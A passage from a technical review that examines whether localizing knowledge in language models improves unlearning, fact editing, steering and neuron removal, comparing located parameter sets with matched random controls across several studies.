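| Fact lookup | 0.002 | 0.995 | 0.110 | 0.613 |
| Full model | 0.000 | 0.985 | 0.196 | 0.595 |
| All MLP blocks | 0.000 | 0.994 | 0.279 | 0.606 |
| Attribution patching | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.767 | 0.602 |
| Random components | 0.952 | 0.980 | 0.822 | 0.612 |
| Causal tracing | 0.201 | 0.998 | 0.849 | 0.611 |

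Fact lookup did much better on the multiple-choice questions than either output-based method, but its lead over the full model was only 0.086. We can learn little from the random components, because unlearning with them barely removed the facts even on the original prompt. Guo and colleagues tuned the learning rate only for fact lookup, causal tracing and the full model, and used the causal tracing rate for the random components. The best rates for the three tuned cases differed by up to a factor of ten.

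In another task, Guo and colleagues trained models to replace the sports of 16 or 64 athletes with wrong ones. They then retrained the edited models on the true answers for half of the athletes and tested them on the other half. Models edited through causal tracing recovered up to 63 percent of the lost accuracy, while those edited in the lookup layers recovered about 20 percent. This is the main evidence that localization makes unlearning robust, but it compares the lookup layers with a method that did badly. In an appendix, they describe the full model, all MLP blocks, random components and random MLP components as "competitive" with fact lookup on the same test. The experiment therefore shows that training the extraction components is a poor choice, but it is much weaker evidence that the lookup layers are better than random ones.

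The multiple-choice results are stronger. Across the editing tasks, fact lookup did better than every other subset, including the random MLP components, and its lead was larger on CounterFact than on sports. In a further test, Guo and colleagues used gradient descent to choose which individual weights to set to zero within each subset. With equal numbers of weights zeroed, only the lookup layers also unlearned the basketball facts in the multiple-choice format. Since every subset went through the same search, the search alone can't explain the lookup layers' advantage.

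When the localized subset contains every MLP block in layers 2 to 8, a random subset matched by layer is impossible because those layers have no other MLP blocks to draw from. The natural control is to train other sets of seven consecutive MLP blocks. Llama-3-8B has 32 layers, so there are 26 such sets, including the localized one. If the localized set ranked first, the p-value would be about 0.04, although overlapping sets are not independent. If several neighboring sets did equally well, the probes would have found a favorable depth rather than the particular layers that hold the facts. LACUNA and *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, which the next section covers, test localized unlearning where the location of the knowledge is known.

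### How the four studies meet the criteria

| Criterion | Fan and colleagues | Habbati and colleagues | Jia and colleagues | Guo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same number of trainable parameters | No scored control | Yes | Not stated for controls | Yes for located and random subsets |
| Control matched by layer and component type | No | No, but layer shares nearly equal | No | By component type only |
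| Several random draws with equal training runs | No | 30 runs per mask and dataset | Three or six trials, spread not given | Number of draws not given |
| Magnitude and gradient subsets | Neither as a control | Fisher only | Magnitude only | Neither for single weights |
| Learning rate and length tuned for each mask | By method, not for the random mask | No | Only the mask's budget described | For three of the subsets |

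Habbati and colleagues claim a tie, so the missing magnitude control matters little to their conclusion. They used SalUn's published learning rate for every mask, which could have favored SalUn and so makes the tie more convincing. The other three studies make positive claims, but none compares its localized subset with several layer-matched random subsets, each with its own learning rate.

### Comparing forgetting and retention together

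In the WAGLE experiments with NPO, LoRA retained 0.061 more than WAGLE but forgot 0.020 less. WAGLE is therefore better only if one values forgetting more than three times as much as retention. Averaging the two scores would rank LoRA first and hide that the order depends on how the two are weighted.

An average can also be high for a method that does nothing. The untouched model has forgotten nothing, yet it averages 0.57, more than the magnitude mask under PO (0.53). SalUn's average gap has a similar weakness, since an improvement on the forget images can offset a loss of test accuracy. If one mask does better on both measures, the measures don't need to be weighted. In *Navigating by Old Maps*, the circuit beat random components on both, but by only about two points on the knowledge task.

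Comparing retention at equal forgetting works only while the forgetting score can still rise. Once a model fails on nearly the whole forget set, more training can keep damaging its other abilities without raising the score. Under NPO, the random mask and WAGLE had almost the same forgetting score (0.955 and 0.960), but both were close to the maximum of 1, so WAGLE's higher retention (0.619 against 0.423) is not clear evidence that it is better. The random mask also retained much less than the dense update (0.562), which is odd because the two should update nearly the same weights. The random runs may have trained further past the point where forgetting was complete.

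Researchers could avoid this problem by using the plot described in the second section, which tracks forgetting against retention over the course of unlearning. They would need to compare retention at a forgetting level that every mask reaches and that is well below the maximum, such as 0.7 on TOFU.

The result will still depend on how forgetting is measured. In Guo and colleagues' experiment, attribution patching scored best on the original basketball prompt, with an accuracy of 0.000 on the forget set and 1.000 on the other facts. But on multiple-choice questions, the same model still answered 77 percent of the unlearned facts correctly, compared with 20 percent after training the full model. A curve based on the original prompt would have ranked attribution patching above full-model training, so the forgetting score should include rephrased questions and accuracy after retraining.

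## Tests where the location of the knowledge is known

Guo and colleagues couldn't check whether the layers they located hold a model's facts about basketball players, because nobody knows where an ordinary language model stores them. A tie with random subsets could therefore mean either that the location of an update doesn't matter or that the localization method found the wrong place. Comparing the method with another localization method can't settle this. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) call such a check circular in *LACUNA*, because it measures only whether two methods agree, and both could be wrong.

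Existing methods would also make a poor standard. Ting-Yun Chang, Jesse Thomason and Robin Jia found that these methods select largely the same neurons for different memorized texts. *Mitigating Memorization in LLMs using Activation Steering* (2025) summarizes their benchmarks as showing that removing those neurons often damages the model's memory of other texts too.

### Writing knowledge into chosen weights

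The alternative is to decide the location before the model learns anything. Researchers invent facts that can't have occurred in the pretraining data, draw a random mask $m$, and train on the facts with the gradient masked:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,(m \odot \nabla\ell(\theta))$$

Training on the facts can then change only the weights in the mask, which become the planted location. An "oracle" unlearning run updates exactly those weights, as if a perfect localization method had found them. If the oracle does no better than a run that updates other weights, poor localization can't explain the result.

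Chang and colleagues used an early version of this design to score localization methods, but did not test unlearning. They fine-tuned a fixed share of the neurons in each layer until the model could reproduce certain passages.

The planted location is the set of weights that training changed. Recall also depends on other weights, which the model uses to recognize the question and to turn what it retrieves into words.

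### Planted vectors against other vectors

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, compared the planted location with a matched control, using the TOFU author profiles and two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Their unit was the value vector, a row of the second matrix in an MLP block, which one neuron adds to the residual stream when it is active.

They first trained the whole model on the retain set. They then drew 10 percent of all value vectors at random and trained only those on the forget set, with a retain loss to protect the rest. They ran unlearning twice from this model. The oracle run updated the vectors that had been trained on the forget set, and the control run updated a random 10 percent drawn from outside them.

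Both regions are random draws of tens of thousands of vectors of the same kind, so they have almost the same number in every layer. The only systematic difference is that one contains the forget set. Lee and colleagues repeated the comparison with five pairs of regions for each of four unlearning losses. Two of these, NPO and a loss that prefers "I don't know" to the original answer (DPO), resemble losses in the WAGLE experiments. The other two are weighted gradient ascent (WGA), which gives the most weight to tokens that the model predicts confidently, and RMU, which pushes the model's activations on forget text toward a random direction.

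They measured memory by extraction strength. If an answer has ten tokens and the model can finish it after seeing the first three, its extraction strength is 0.7. They mixed the weights of the original and unlearned models in 21 proportions to get a curve of forgetting against retention. The table gives the area under that curve, averaged over five pairs of regions, and a higher value is better.

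| Loss | Llama 3.1, planted | Llama 3.1, other | OLMo 2, planted | OLMo 2, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WGA | 0.593 | 0.586 | 0.605 | 0.609 |
| NPO | 0.619 | 0.625 | 0.639 | 0.638 |
| DPO | 0.492 | 0.497 | 0.568 | 0.561 |
| RMU | 0.502 | 0.506 | 0.439 | 0.437 |

The planted region did better in four of the eight comparisons and worse in the other four. The largest gap was 0.007, while the standard deviation between regions was 0.011 to 0.030. On a second measure, the quality of forgetting once the model has lost 5 percent of its general ability, the planted region did better in five of eight cases. All 16 p-values were above 0.3. With five pairs, a single comparison could have missed a difference of about 0.02, but probably not a much larger one. A smaller experiment with invented personal records gave 0.482 for the planted region and 0.473 for the other (p = 0.44).

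The form of an MLP block suggests why the other vectors work. Its output is a weighted sum of value vectors,

$$M(x) = \sum_i m_i(x)\,v_i$$

where $m_i(x)$ is the activation of neuron $i$ on input $x$. Suppose a block has two neurons, with activations of 2 and 1 on a question about an invented author. If training planted the answer by adding $\delta$ to $v_1$, the output moved by $2\delta$. Subtracting $2\delta$ from $v_2$ cancels this exactly, without touching $v_1$. The repair may disturb other inputs. On a question where the activations are 1 and 3, the planted change adds $\delta$ and the repair subtracts $6\delta$. But with more than a thousand free vectors in each layer, training can probably find a combination that cancels the forgotten answers and does little harm elsewhere.

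Lee and colleagues trained one region at a time to make the output of every MLP block match that of the model that had never seen the forget set. Training each of three random regions matched those outputs about as closely as training the planted region did. They tested only Llama 3.1, with a single planted region.

They conclude that no fixed set of parameters has to change for unlearning to succeed. This conclusion is about the model's outputs just after unlearning. If the repair only cancels the planted change, that change is still in the weights, and later training might expose it. They did not run a relearning test to check this.

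They also compared random regions with three localization methods on ordinary fine-tuned models, where all the weights had learned the forget set. The methods were WAGLE, MemFlex, which compares forget and retain gradients, and one that selects the most active vectors. Random regions had the best average on both measures for both models. The advantage was clear for OLMo 2, at 0.582 against 0.508 to 0.542, and small for Llama 3.1, at 0.529 against 0.491 to 0.525. WAGLE's original version, which selects 80 percent of individual weights, scored 0.532 against 0.536 for a random 80 percent, so the small lead that Jia and colleagues reported for it did not reappear.

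### How precisely unlearning methods hit planted weights

LACUNA, a testbed from July 2026, plants the knowledge in randomly chosen individual weights. Boglioni and colleagues divided 1,200 synthetic people, with details such as email addresses and phone numbers, into six groups and assigned each group a random 5 percent of the weights, with no overlap. They then continued pretraining OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion parameters on a mixture of personal data, questions about it and ordinary text. Each group's data updated only that group's weights, while ordinary text updated all weights. Three groups form the forget set, so its knowledge was planted in 15 percent of the weights, and the other three form the retain set.

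They measured precision by scoring each weight on how much an unlearning method had changed it, or how far the method had reversed the planted change, and then computing the AUC. This is the probability that a randomly chosen planted weight scores higher than a randomly chosen other weight. An AUC of 0.5 means the method changed both kinds of weight alike. They tried many scoring rules and reported the highest AUC for each method.

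They tested three published methods. AlphaEdit changes the MLP output matrices in a few early layers while trying to leave preserved facts unchanged. MemFlex updates the modules where forget and retain gradients diverge. SimNPO, a simplified version of NPO, updates every weight. Their own baseline, OracleGrad, restricts gradient difference to the true forget mask. The table shows the 7-billion-parameter model after unlearning either email addresses or phone numbers. The forget columns give the percentage of answer tokens that the model still predicts correctly, so lower is better.

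| Method | Precision (AUC) | Forget, email | Forget, phone | MMLU change, email | MMLU change, phone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 0.500 | 37.1 | 29.5 | +0.2 | +0.1 |
| MemFlex | 0.500 | 1.6 | 9.9 | −1.5 | +0.2 |
| SimNPO | 0.512 | 9.8 | 1.1 | −28.8 | −30.8 |
| OracleGrad | 0.911 | 1.6 | 11.0 | −1.5 | −0.4 |

Across both models and all four kinds of personal data, SimNPO's precision never exceeded 0.516, and AlphaEdit's and MemFlex's never exceeded 0.501. OracleGrad's precision is high by construction.

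Methods that select whole components almost inevitably score low in this design because the planted weights are scattered at random. Every layer and matrix contains the same share of them, so choosing one component over another can't raise precision. Boglioni and colleagues also measured precision within the components that AlphaEdit and MemFlex edit and found it no better. Gradients can't easily separate the planted weights from the others either. If an output is the sum of two weights and training raised only one of them to store a fact, the gradient that lowers the output is the same for both. SimNPO's near-chance precision may therefore reflect this limit of gradients more than a defect in SimNPO.

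OracleGrad achieved good forgetting with little damage. It lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's score on MMLU, a test of broad knowledge, by at most 1.5 points, whereas SimNPO lowered it by 25 to 31 points. The difference was much narrower on the smaller model, where OracleGrad lowered the score by at most 1.2 points and SimNPO by 0.7 to 2.9. SimNPO removed phone numbers more completely than OracleGrad on both models. MemFlex, with a precision of 0.500, matched OracleGrad's forgetting on the larger model, but it reduced the probability of the correct retained answers to between 0 and 25 percent, while OracleGrad kept it above 99 percent.

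The forget and retain sets always contain different kinds of data, such as email addresses in one and driver's license numbers in the other. A model that stopped answering all questions about email addresses would therefore score well on both, even though it had lost the addresses of people it was supposed to remember.

The relearning test fine-tuned each unlearned model on other people's personal data, then asked for the forgotten details 200 times per person. AlphaEdit and MemFlex leaked email addresses from many of the 100 forgotten profiles, SimNPO from fewer, and OracleGrad from the fewest. SimNPO and OracleGrad resisted relearning equally well for phone numbers and driver's licenses. MemFlex leaked no phone numbers on the larger model, which Boglioni and colleagues treat as an isolated exception.

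### Accurate localization and the better intervention

In *Storage Is Not Strategy*, Qian, Hong and colleagues (2026) planted synthetic facts in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model through two sets of parameters, apparently the model's original weights (the backbone) and added LoRA matrices. A localization score identified which set held a fact with an AUROC of 0.981 (the same measure as LACUNA's AUC). They then used NPO to unlearn 36 facts, once through each set, with about 6 million trainable parameters each time. Unlearning through LoRA worked better for 35 of the 36 facts. The set that stored the fact was the better one for unlearning it in only 17 cases.

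The agreement on 17 of 36 facts is close to what the other result implies. If half of the facts were in each set, as the 18 matched pairs in the localization test suggest, always choosing LoRA would agree with storage 18 times. An agreement of 17 means that the single exception was a fact stored in LoRA. The experiment therefore shows that NPO worked better on LoRA wherever the fact was stored. It is weaker evidence about location, because LoRA matrices and backbone weights differ in kind. A matched control would have used the same kind of parameter in both places.

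A finer test is whether LoRA's lead shrinks when the backbone holds the fact. Across 36 facts, the correlation between the storage score and LoRA's lead was −0.23 (p ≈ 0.18), so the result is inconclusive.

Qian and colleagues propose choosing parameters by the predicted effect of the unlearning update. Let $u_0$ be the direction of the first update, and let $g_q$ be the gradient of a diagnostic loss $q$ at the starting weights. For a group of weights $g$, with $P_g$ keeping only that group's entries, the predicted effect on the diagnostic is

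$$e_{g,q} = -\langle P_g\,g_q,\; P_g\,u_0 \rangle$$

There are four diagnostics. Let $f$ be the group's predicted effect on forgetting, $r$ the predicted damage to the retain set, $p$ the damage to other protected behavior and $n$ the change on neutral text. The Intervention Score is

$$s = \frac{f - \max(r, p, 0)}{|n| + \epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant. Suppose group A has a forgetting effect of 0.9, a retain damage of 0.5 and a neutral change of 0.4, and group B has 0.5, 0.1 and 0.2. With no damage to protected behavior and a negligible $\epsilon$, A scores 1 and B scores 2, so B ranks higher although A forgets more. The score is a gradient subset that takes account of side effects, and it uses no information about where the model stores the fact.

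Equal-sized subsets chosen separately for NPO and SimNPO had an overlap (intersection over union) of 0.143, which means they shared a quarter of their weights. The subsets covered at most about 1 percent of the candidate weights, so two random ones would have had an overlap below 0.01. The objective clearly changes which weights look best, but part of the mismatch could be noise.

On the TOFU task, subsets chosen by the Intervention Score beat random subsets by only 0.003 under NPO and 0.002 under SimNPO. Random subsets beat those chosen by a storage score by 0.028 under NPO and 0.155 under SimNPO. On LACUNA, the storage subset beat the random one, scoring 5.84 against 5.11 under NPO and 1.49 against 1.04 under SimNPO. But these subsets consisted of whole matrix columns of about 4,000 weights, and close to 15 percent of the weights in every such column are planted. The LACUNA comparison therefore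 can't show whether targeting the planted weights helps.

The results under gradient difference were mixed. The full method, DIR-R, starts from the Intervention Score and reconsiders the subset late in unlearning. When a short trial looks promising, it runs several alternatives to the end and keeps the one with the best final score. It therefore can't do worse than the fixed subset, and some of its gain may be luck in picking the best of five. Its gain over the fixed subset had a mean of 0.165 and a median of 0.0025 across four kinds of personal data, with three seeds each.

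Five of the eight rival selection methods had higher averages than DIR-R. Projected Causal had the highest, at 109.7, compared with 102.6 for DIR-R. Most of the shortfall came from birth cities, where all eight rivals outscored DIR-R by 6 to 28 points. Without birth cities, which Qian and colleagues excluded after seeing the results, DIR-R led Projected Causal by 0.014. In a rerun with new seeds, Projected Causal led by 0.86. The comparison did not include a random subset. Scores were near 100, compared with about 6 under NPO, which suggests that the forgetting score keeps rising as the loss grows. This would give higher scores to methods that push the model well past forgetting.

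### Why the oracle wins in one test and ties in another

Lee and colleagues found no benefit from knowing the planted location, while Boglioni and colleagues conclude that precise targeting makes unlearning better and more robust. Lee and colleagues used the same loss and the same number of trainable weights for the oracle and its control. In Boglioni and colleagues' comparison, OracleGrad differs from SimNPO in loss, settings and budget as well as location, since SimNPO updates every weight. As the previous section showed, freezing weights can by itself reduce the damage from a gradient step.

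OracleGrad has a second advantage in LACUNA, because the retained profiles sit in separate weights, all of which it leaves frozen. In the other design the whole model had learned the retain set, so updating the planted vectors could damage retained facts as easily as updating any other vectors. A fair control for OracleGrad would run gradient difference on a random 15 percent of the weights, drawn from the 70 percent that hold neither the forget set nor the retain set. If this control retained as much as OracleGrad, the benefit would come from avoiding the retained profiles, not from finding the forgotten ones. Boglioni and colleagues report no such run.

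The two studies also measure different things. If unlearning leaves a planted fact in place and other weights cancel it, the model's answers won't show that the fact is still there, but further training could undo the cancellation. Both results could then be right, and location would affect only whether the unlearning lasts. The email result fits this account. The numerical fields are evidence against a strong version of it, because SimNPO was as resistant as OracleGrad there despite having almost no precision.

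In the one well-matched test, knowing where the knowledge is stored did not improve the balance between forgetting and retention. It may improve resistance to relearning, but the evidence for that covers only one kind of personal data and comes from a comparison between different losses. Running LACUNA's relearning attack on the paired regions of Lee and colleagues would test this more directly than either study does.

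The Qwen experiment doesn't conflict with LACUNA's oracle either. It compares LoRA parameters with backbone weights, and LoRA could work better for NPO even if the planted weights were the best ones to change within the backbone.

### Whether planted knowledge resembles ordinary knowledge

These tests plant knowledge in randomly chosen parameters, whereas in ordinary training the gradients determine where it is stored. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their findings may not carry over to models that learned with all their parameters. They chose 10 percent of value vectors because training only those worked about as well as training everything. In LACUNA, models trained with masks of 1 and 2 percent did not store the personal data to a usable degree, and even at 5 percent they memorized less than models trained without a mask.

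The random placement could bias the tests in either direction. It removes any functional difference between the planted region and its control, so a tie is expected if value vectors are roughly interchangeable. An ordinary model may have stages that aren't interchangeable, such as the lookup and extraction layers that Guo and colleagues describe, and the tie on random regions doesn't show that choosing between those stages is pointless. Boglioni and colleagues also planted knowledge in whole heads and neurons, which the models memorized about as well as knowledge planted in scattered weights, but did not test unlearning on this version.

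Confinement can also make the knowledge easier to remove, which would inflate an oracle's results. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, trained six language models of 254 million parameters on Wikipedia. For a varying share of the training steps, articles on biology could update only one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP neurons in each layer. More confinement also made the model's representations of biology and other topics more distinct. The researchers then removed biology with three standard methods, none of which used the location of the knowledge.

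At the same level of forgetting, the models with the most confinement lost about a quarter as much on other topics as the ordinary model under two methods. Under the third, the ordinary model lost about 1.3 times as much as they did, but the standard errors overlapped. Confinement thus helped even though no one used the location, so results from planted knowledge probably understate how much damage unlearning does in ordinary models. The experiment doesn't show whether the benefit came from the more distinct representations, as Wybitul and colleagues believe, or from another effect of the training.

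This makes planting useful outside research. Boglioni and colleagues suggest that developers who must train on sensitive data confine it to chosen weights from the start, so they know where to find it if they later have to remove it.

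## Edits, steering and removal at located and random sites

Many localization claims rest on lighter interventions than training thousands of weights, such as calculating an edit to one matrix, adding a vector to the output of a few attention heads while the model runs, or removing some neurons. Intervening at located sites has mostly worked little or no better than intervening at other sites when the goal was to make a model do something new, but it has often worked much better when the goal was to break something the model already does.

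### Editing a fact where tracing finds it, and elsewhere

The dispute over editing began with Hase and colleagues, who compared localization and edit success for individual facts. They used 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, completes correctly. For each fact, they ran causal tracing on the MLP blocks, restoring the clean outputs of five neighboring layers at a time. They then used ROME to insert a false answer at each of nine layers separately. The matrix ROME edits has the same shape in every layer, so each layer is a control for the others, matched in size and component type.

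An edit's score was the rise in the false answer's probability as a share of the largest possible rise. An edit that lifts the false answer from 0.02 to 0.90 scores 0.88/0.98, or about 0.90. The average score was 99 percent at layer 6, ROME's default, and above 96 percent at every other tested layer except the last. Tracing placed many facts outside the layers that ROME and similar methods edit, for example in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, but edits at the usual layers still changed those facts. The correlation between the tracing effect and the edit's success was slightly negative at layer 6 (−0.13) and close to zero at most other layers.

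Hase and colleagues also tried versions of the task that should suit tracing better, such as erasing a fact instead of replacing it. The table shows the share of the variation in edit scores that a regression explains using only the edited layer, and the share it explains when the tracing effect is added. The fine-tuning columns refer to ordinary gradient training of five adjacent layers, with a limit on how far each weight can move.

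| Goal of the edit | ROME, layer | ROME, layer and tracing | Fine-tuning, layer | Fine-tuning, layer and tracing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a false answer | 0.947 | 0.948 | 0.775 | 0.777 |
| Produce the answer the model gives to a noised subject | 0.294 | 0.310 | 0.751 | 0.752 |
| Erase the true answer | 0.857 | 0.858 | 0.698 | 0.700 |
| Strengthen the true answer | 0.880 | 0.880 | 0.424 | 0.436 |
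| Force the true answer despite a noised subject | 0.422 | 0.425 | 0.634 | 0.666 |

Tracing added the most, 3.2 percentage points, for the last goal, which imitates the tracing procedure and has little practical use. It added almost nothing for erasing a fact, where we would most expect the fact's location to matter.

The first row is weaker evidence than it looks. Nearly every layer scores above 96 percent, which leaves tracing little variation to explain, and the 94.7 percent explained by the choice of layer probably mostly reflects the gap between the last layer and the rest. Scores on paraphrased prompts vary more, so they are a fairer test. On these, the choice of layer explained 27.9 percent of the variation in ROME's success at inserting false answers, and tracing added only 2.4 points, though most of the variation remained unexplained. Hase and colleagues also repeated the analysis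 on the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers, in case the other facts were too spread out to have a location, and the result hardly changed.

Hase and colleagues tuned each editing method only at layer 6, which put the other layers at a disadvantage and makes the near-tie across layers more convincing. The choice of layer still matters, because always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than editing the layer that tracing identified for each fact. Testing a few layers on a sample of facts would show this without tracing. The experiments cover two older models and short English prompts, and the researchers warn that larger models may behave differently.

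Guo and colleagues, whose unlearning experiments appear in an earlier section, partly answer this by arguing that output-based tracing finds the components that extract a fact. A better method might therefore still find the right layers. That would justify localization in general, but not choosing an edit layer by causal tracing.

### Steering toward truthful answers

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tested a case where the located sites had seemed clearly special. They started from inference-time intervention (ITI), a published method for making a model's answers more truthful. ITI trains a small classifier on the output of each attention head to distinguish true answers from false ones, then selects the heads whose classifiers are most accurate. In each selected head, it adds a fixed vector at every step of the answer:

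$$r^{l+1} = r^{l+1}_{\text{orig}} + \alpha \sum_{h} W^l_h\, \theta^l_h$$

Here $r^{l+1}$ is the residual stream after layer $l$, and $W^l_h$ is the matrix that maps the output of head $h$ into it. The vector $\theta^l_h$ points from the head's average output on false answers to its average output on true ones, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the intervention.

Wang and Veitch applied ITI to Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 heads, and tested it on TruthfulQA, 817 questions that people often answer wrongly because of common misconceptions. They multiplied a truthfulness score by an informativeness score, since a model can avoid false statements by saying nothing useful. The 16 located heads did much better than 16 random sets of 16 heads, with a p-value of 1.6 × 10⁻⁸. With 16 draws, the rank test described earlier can't give a p-value below 0.06, so this one must rely on further assumptions about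 how the scores vary. Even so, many random sets had no noticeable effect on truthfulness, which made the located heads look special.

But ITI puts random heads at a disadvantage. It chooses heads by how well their outputs separate true from false answers, and it calculates the added vector from the same separation. If a random head has the same average output for both kinds of answer, the difference between the averages is zero and ITI adds nothing at that head, even if some other vector there would have made the answers truthful.

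Wang and Veitch therefore trained the best intervention for each set of heads. They used pairs of true and false answers and a training objective that raises the probability of the true answer relative to the false one, up to a threshold. The intervention has the form

$$r^{l+1} = r^{l+1}_{\text{orig}} + \langle a^l, o^l\rangle \sum_{h} W^l_h\, b^l_h$$

where training sets the vectors $a^l$ and $b^l_h$, and $b^l_h$ is zero for every head outside the chosen set. The vector $o^l$ contains the outputs of all the heads in the layer, so the strength of the intervention now depends on the input.

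At the located heads, this worked about as well as training the output matrices of every head in the model. It often worked just as well at the random sets that had failed under ITI. Wang and Veitch then trained 24 random heads one at a time. Five of them matched the result of training every head, and none of the five had high classifier accuracy.

The single-head result helps explain the result for sets of 16. If about 5 in 24 heads are good enough alone, and a set does at least as well as its best head, a random set of 16 contains a good head with probability $1 - (19/24)^{16}$, or about 98 percent. The single-head result also shows that some heads are better to steer than others when only one is steered, since 19 of the 24 did worse, but the classifiers did not find the better ones.

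The intervention is also only partly local, because $b^l_h$ is restricted to the chosen heads but $a^l$ can read the output of every head in the layer. An intervention that writes through one random head can therefore use information from a located head in the same layer. A stricter test would restrict $a^l$ to the chosen heads too. Located heads also kept a slight advantage in multiple-choice accuracy, which is measured by comparing the probabilities of given answers instead of judging the answers that the model writes.

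Each control needs the intervention that works best for it. A vector calculated from activations suits heads selected using activations, just as a learning rate tuned for one mask suits that mask. If a located site outperforms its controls only when the controls use the intervention designed for that site, the choice of intervention may explain the advantage.

### Heads chosen for another task

Yin, Ye and Durrett (2024) also trained the intervention for each set of heads they compared in *LOFIT*, but found that located heads worked better. Their method first trains a scaling factor for every head's output, with a penalty that keeps most factors small, and selects the 3 percent of heads whose factors grew the most. It then discards the factors and trains a constant vector for each selected head, which is added to that head's output. They used at most 500 training examples per task.

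The intervention can matter much more than the site. In Llama 2-7B, at heads chosen by classifiers, ITI's calculated vectors gave an average accuracy of 45.4 percent over three tasks, and trained vectors gave 72.5 percent. Trained vectors at random heads gave 68.8 percent. Training the vectors therefore added about 27 points, while choosing the heads by classifier rather than at random added about 4.

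Yin and colleagues also used heads selected for a different task as a control. The tasks were TruthfulQA, MQuAKE (questions that follow from a fact changed in the prompt) and CLUTRR (reasoning about family relationships). The table shows their accuracy averaged over three models, and each column is the task on which they trained and tested the vectors.

| Heads selected for | TruthfulQA | MQuAKE | CLUTRR |
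|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 58.4 | 71.1 | 86.8 |
| MQuAKE | 49.8 | 73.0 | 88.7 |
| CLUTRR | 51.2 | 70.5 | 88.7 |
| None (random heads) | 52.0 | 68.1 | 88.2 |

On TruthfulQA, the task's own heads were better than all the others by at least six points, and heads from the other tasks did no better than random ones. On MQuAKE, the task's own heads were better by two to five points. On CLUTRR, the choice of heads hardly mattered, perhaps because random heads did well.

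These results are probably consistent with those of Wang and Veitch. The TruthfulQA scores in the table are multiple-choice accuracies, the one measure on which located heads also kept an advantage in Wang and Veitch's experiments. A constant vector is also a weaker intervention than one whose strength depends on the input, so the choice of site may matter more.

Yin and colleagues tried other random schemes, such as drawing equally from every layer or favoring more important layers, and reported the uniform scheme because it did best. That is good practice because it gives the strongest random baseline. But the comparison is weak evidence that the selected heads carry out the task, because the selection step had already trained on the task's examples with a loss much like the one used for the vectors. The step searches for good places to train, like the learned masks in an earlier section,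 and the heads it found may have had no special role in the original model.

### Removing language neurons

Removal gives very different results. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) looks for neurons in MLP blocks that respond differently to one language. The researchers recorded each neuron's activations on Wikipedia text in seven languages and measured how much the distributions for the different languages overlap. They selected the 2,972 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B for which one language's distribution stood apart from the others. They then replaced each selected neuron's activation with its average over the other languages and measured how much worse the model predicted new text.

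This intervention moves each neuron by the same gap that led to its selection, so the damage might come from the size of the movement. The researchers tested this with three seeds by drawing random neurons from outside the selected groups, with the same number in each layer, and moving each by as many standard deviations as its counterpart (between 1.6 and 2.2). The average loss per token in the target language rose by 1.198 for the selected neurons and by 0.013 for the random ones. The intervention cut the model's typical probability for the correct next token to about 30 percent of its original value, while the control cut it to about 99 percent. In a second model, SmolLM3-3B, the loss increases were 1.395 and 0.010.

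Intervening on the selected neurons also hardly affected the other languages, raising their loss by only 0.006, whereas intervening on random neurons raised the loss equally in the target language and the others. The effect on task accuracy was smaller but just as selective. On a reading comprehension test where the model scored 47.0 percent and chance is 25 percent, the intervention lowered accuracy by 4.9 points in the target language and did not change it on average in the others.

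The control matches displacement in units of each neuron's own standard deviation, but the effect on the rest of the network also depends on the size of that standard deviation and on how strongly the neuron writes to the residual stream. If both are larger for the selected neurons, the control made a smaller change to the stream. Matching the length of the change in the residual stream would rule this out, although a difference in scale seems unlikely to explain a nearly hundredfold gap or the selectivity.

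The way researchers group neurons can hide their importance. Most of the neurons that distinguish Chinese also respond to another language, usually Japanese. Removing the 232 neurons that Chinese and Japanese share raised the loss by 1.24 on Chinese and 0.92 on Japanese. Removing the neurons assigned only to Chinese raised the loss on Chinese by just 0.01, which on its own would look like a failed localization.

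### Matching the size of a weight edit

Cui, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DV-Lens*, used the most carefully sized control of these studies. They estimated how each column of a weight matrix affects the model's output words after the later layers have processed it, then ranked the columns by their effect on a chosen concept, such as a country. They edited the top 0.05 to 5 percent by removing the part of each column that points toward the concept, adding a push toward another concept, or doing both. They tested 21 models on ten concepts and counted an edit as successful if the model's answer changed as intended.

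Each located edit had a control edit to the same number of other columns in the same matrices. The control columns had nearly the same norm rank as the located columns (within 5 percent where possible). The control changes had the same lengths as the located ones but random directions. The located edits succeeded in 30.82 percent of cases and the control edits in 3.13 percent. When the edits covered all matrix types at once, the success rates were 49.49 and 3.27 percent.

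This control rules out the size of the edit as an explanation, but it changes both the columns and the direction. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 1/64 with any given direction, so less than 2 percent of the control edit's length points toward or away from the concept. The control edit would probably have failed at the located columns too. Testing the concept's direction at random columns and a random direction at the located columns would separate the effect of the columns from that of the direction. If the concept's direction worked equally well at random columns, the located columns would not be special.

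For each model and type of edit, Cui and colleagues chose the best of six strengths, using the same ten concepts on which they report results. They gave the control the resulting edit length instead of tuning its strength separately. They drew only one random control for each edit, and acknowledge that this doesn't measure how much random controls vary.

The 30.82 percent figure combines removal with the other two kinds of edit, and the "removal" edits often did more than remove. An edit of strength 1 subtracts the part of a column that points toward the concept. Strengths went up to 8, and an edit of strength 8 reverses that part and makes it seven times as large. This pushes the model away from the concept, so the edit is closer to steering.

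Removal also counts as successful whenever the original answer is missing from the text. In one example, the model placed the Grand Mosque of Paris in "Paris, France" before the edit and gave only a district of the city afterward. This counted as removing France, though the model may well have kept the fact. The control edits had a low success rate, so random changes of the same size at least rarely produce such omissions.

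### When disruption at other sites does as much

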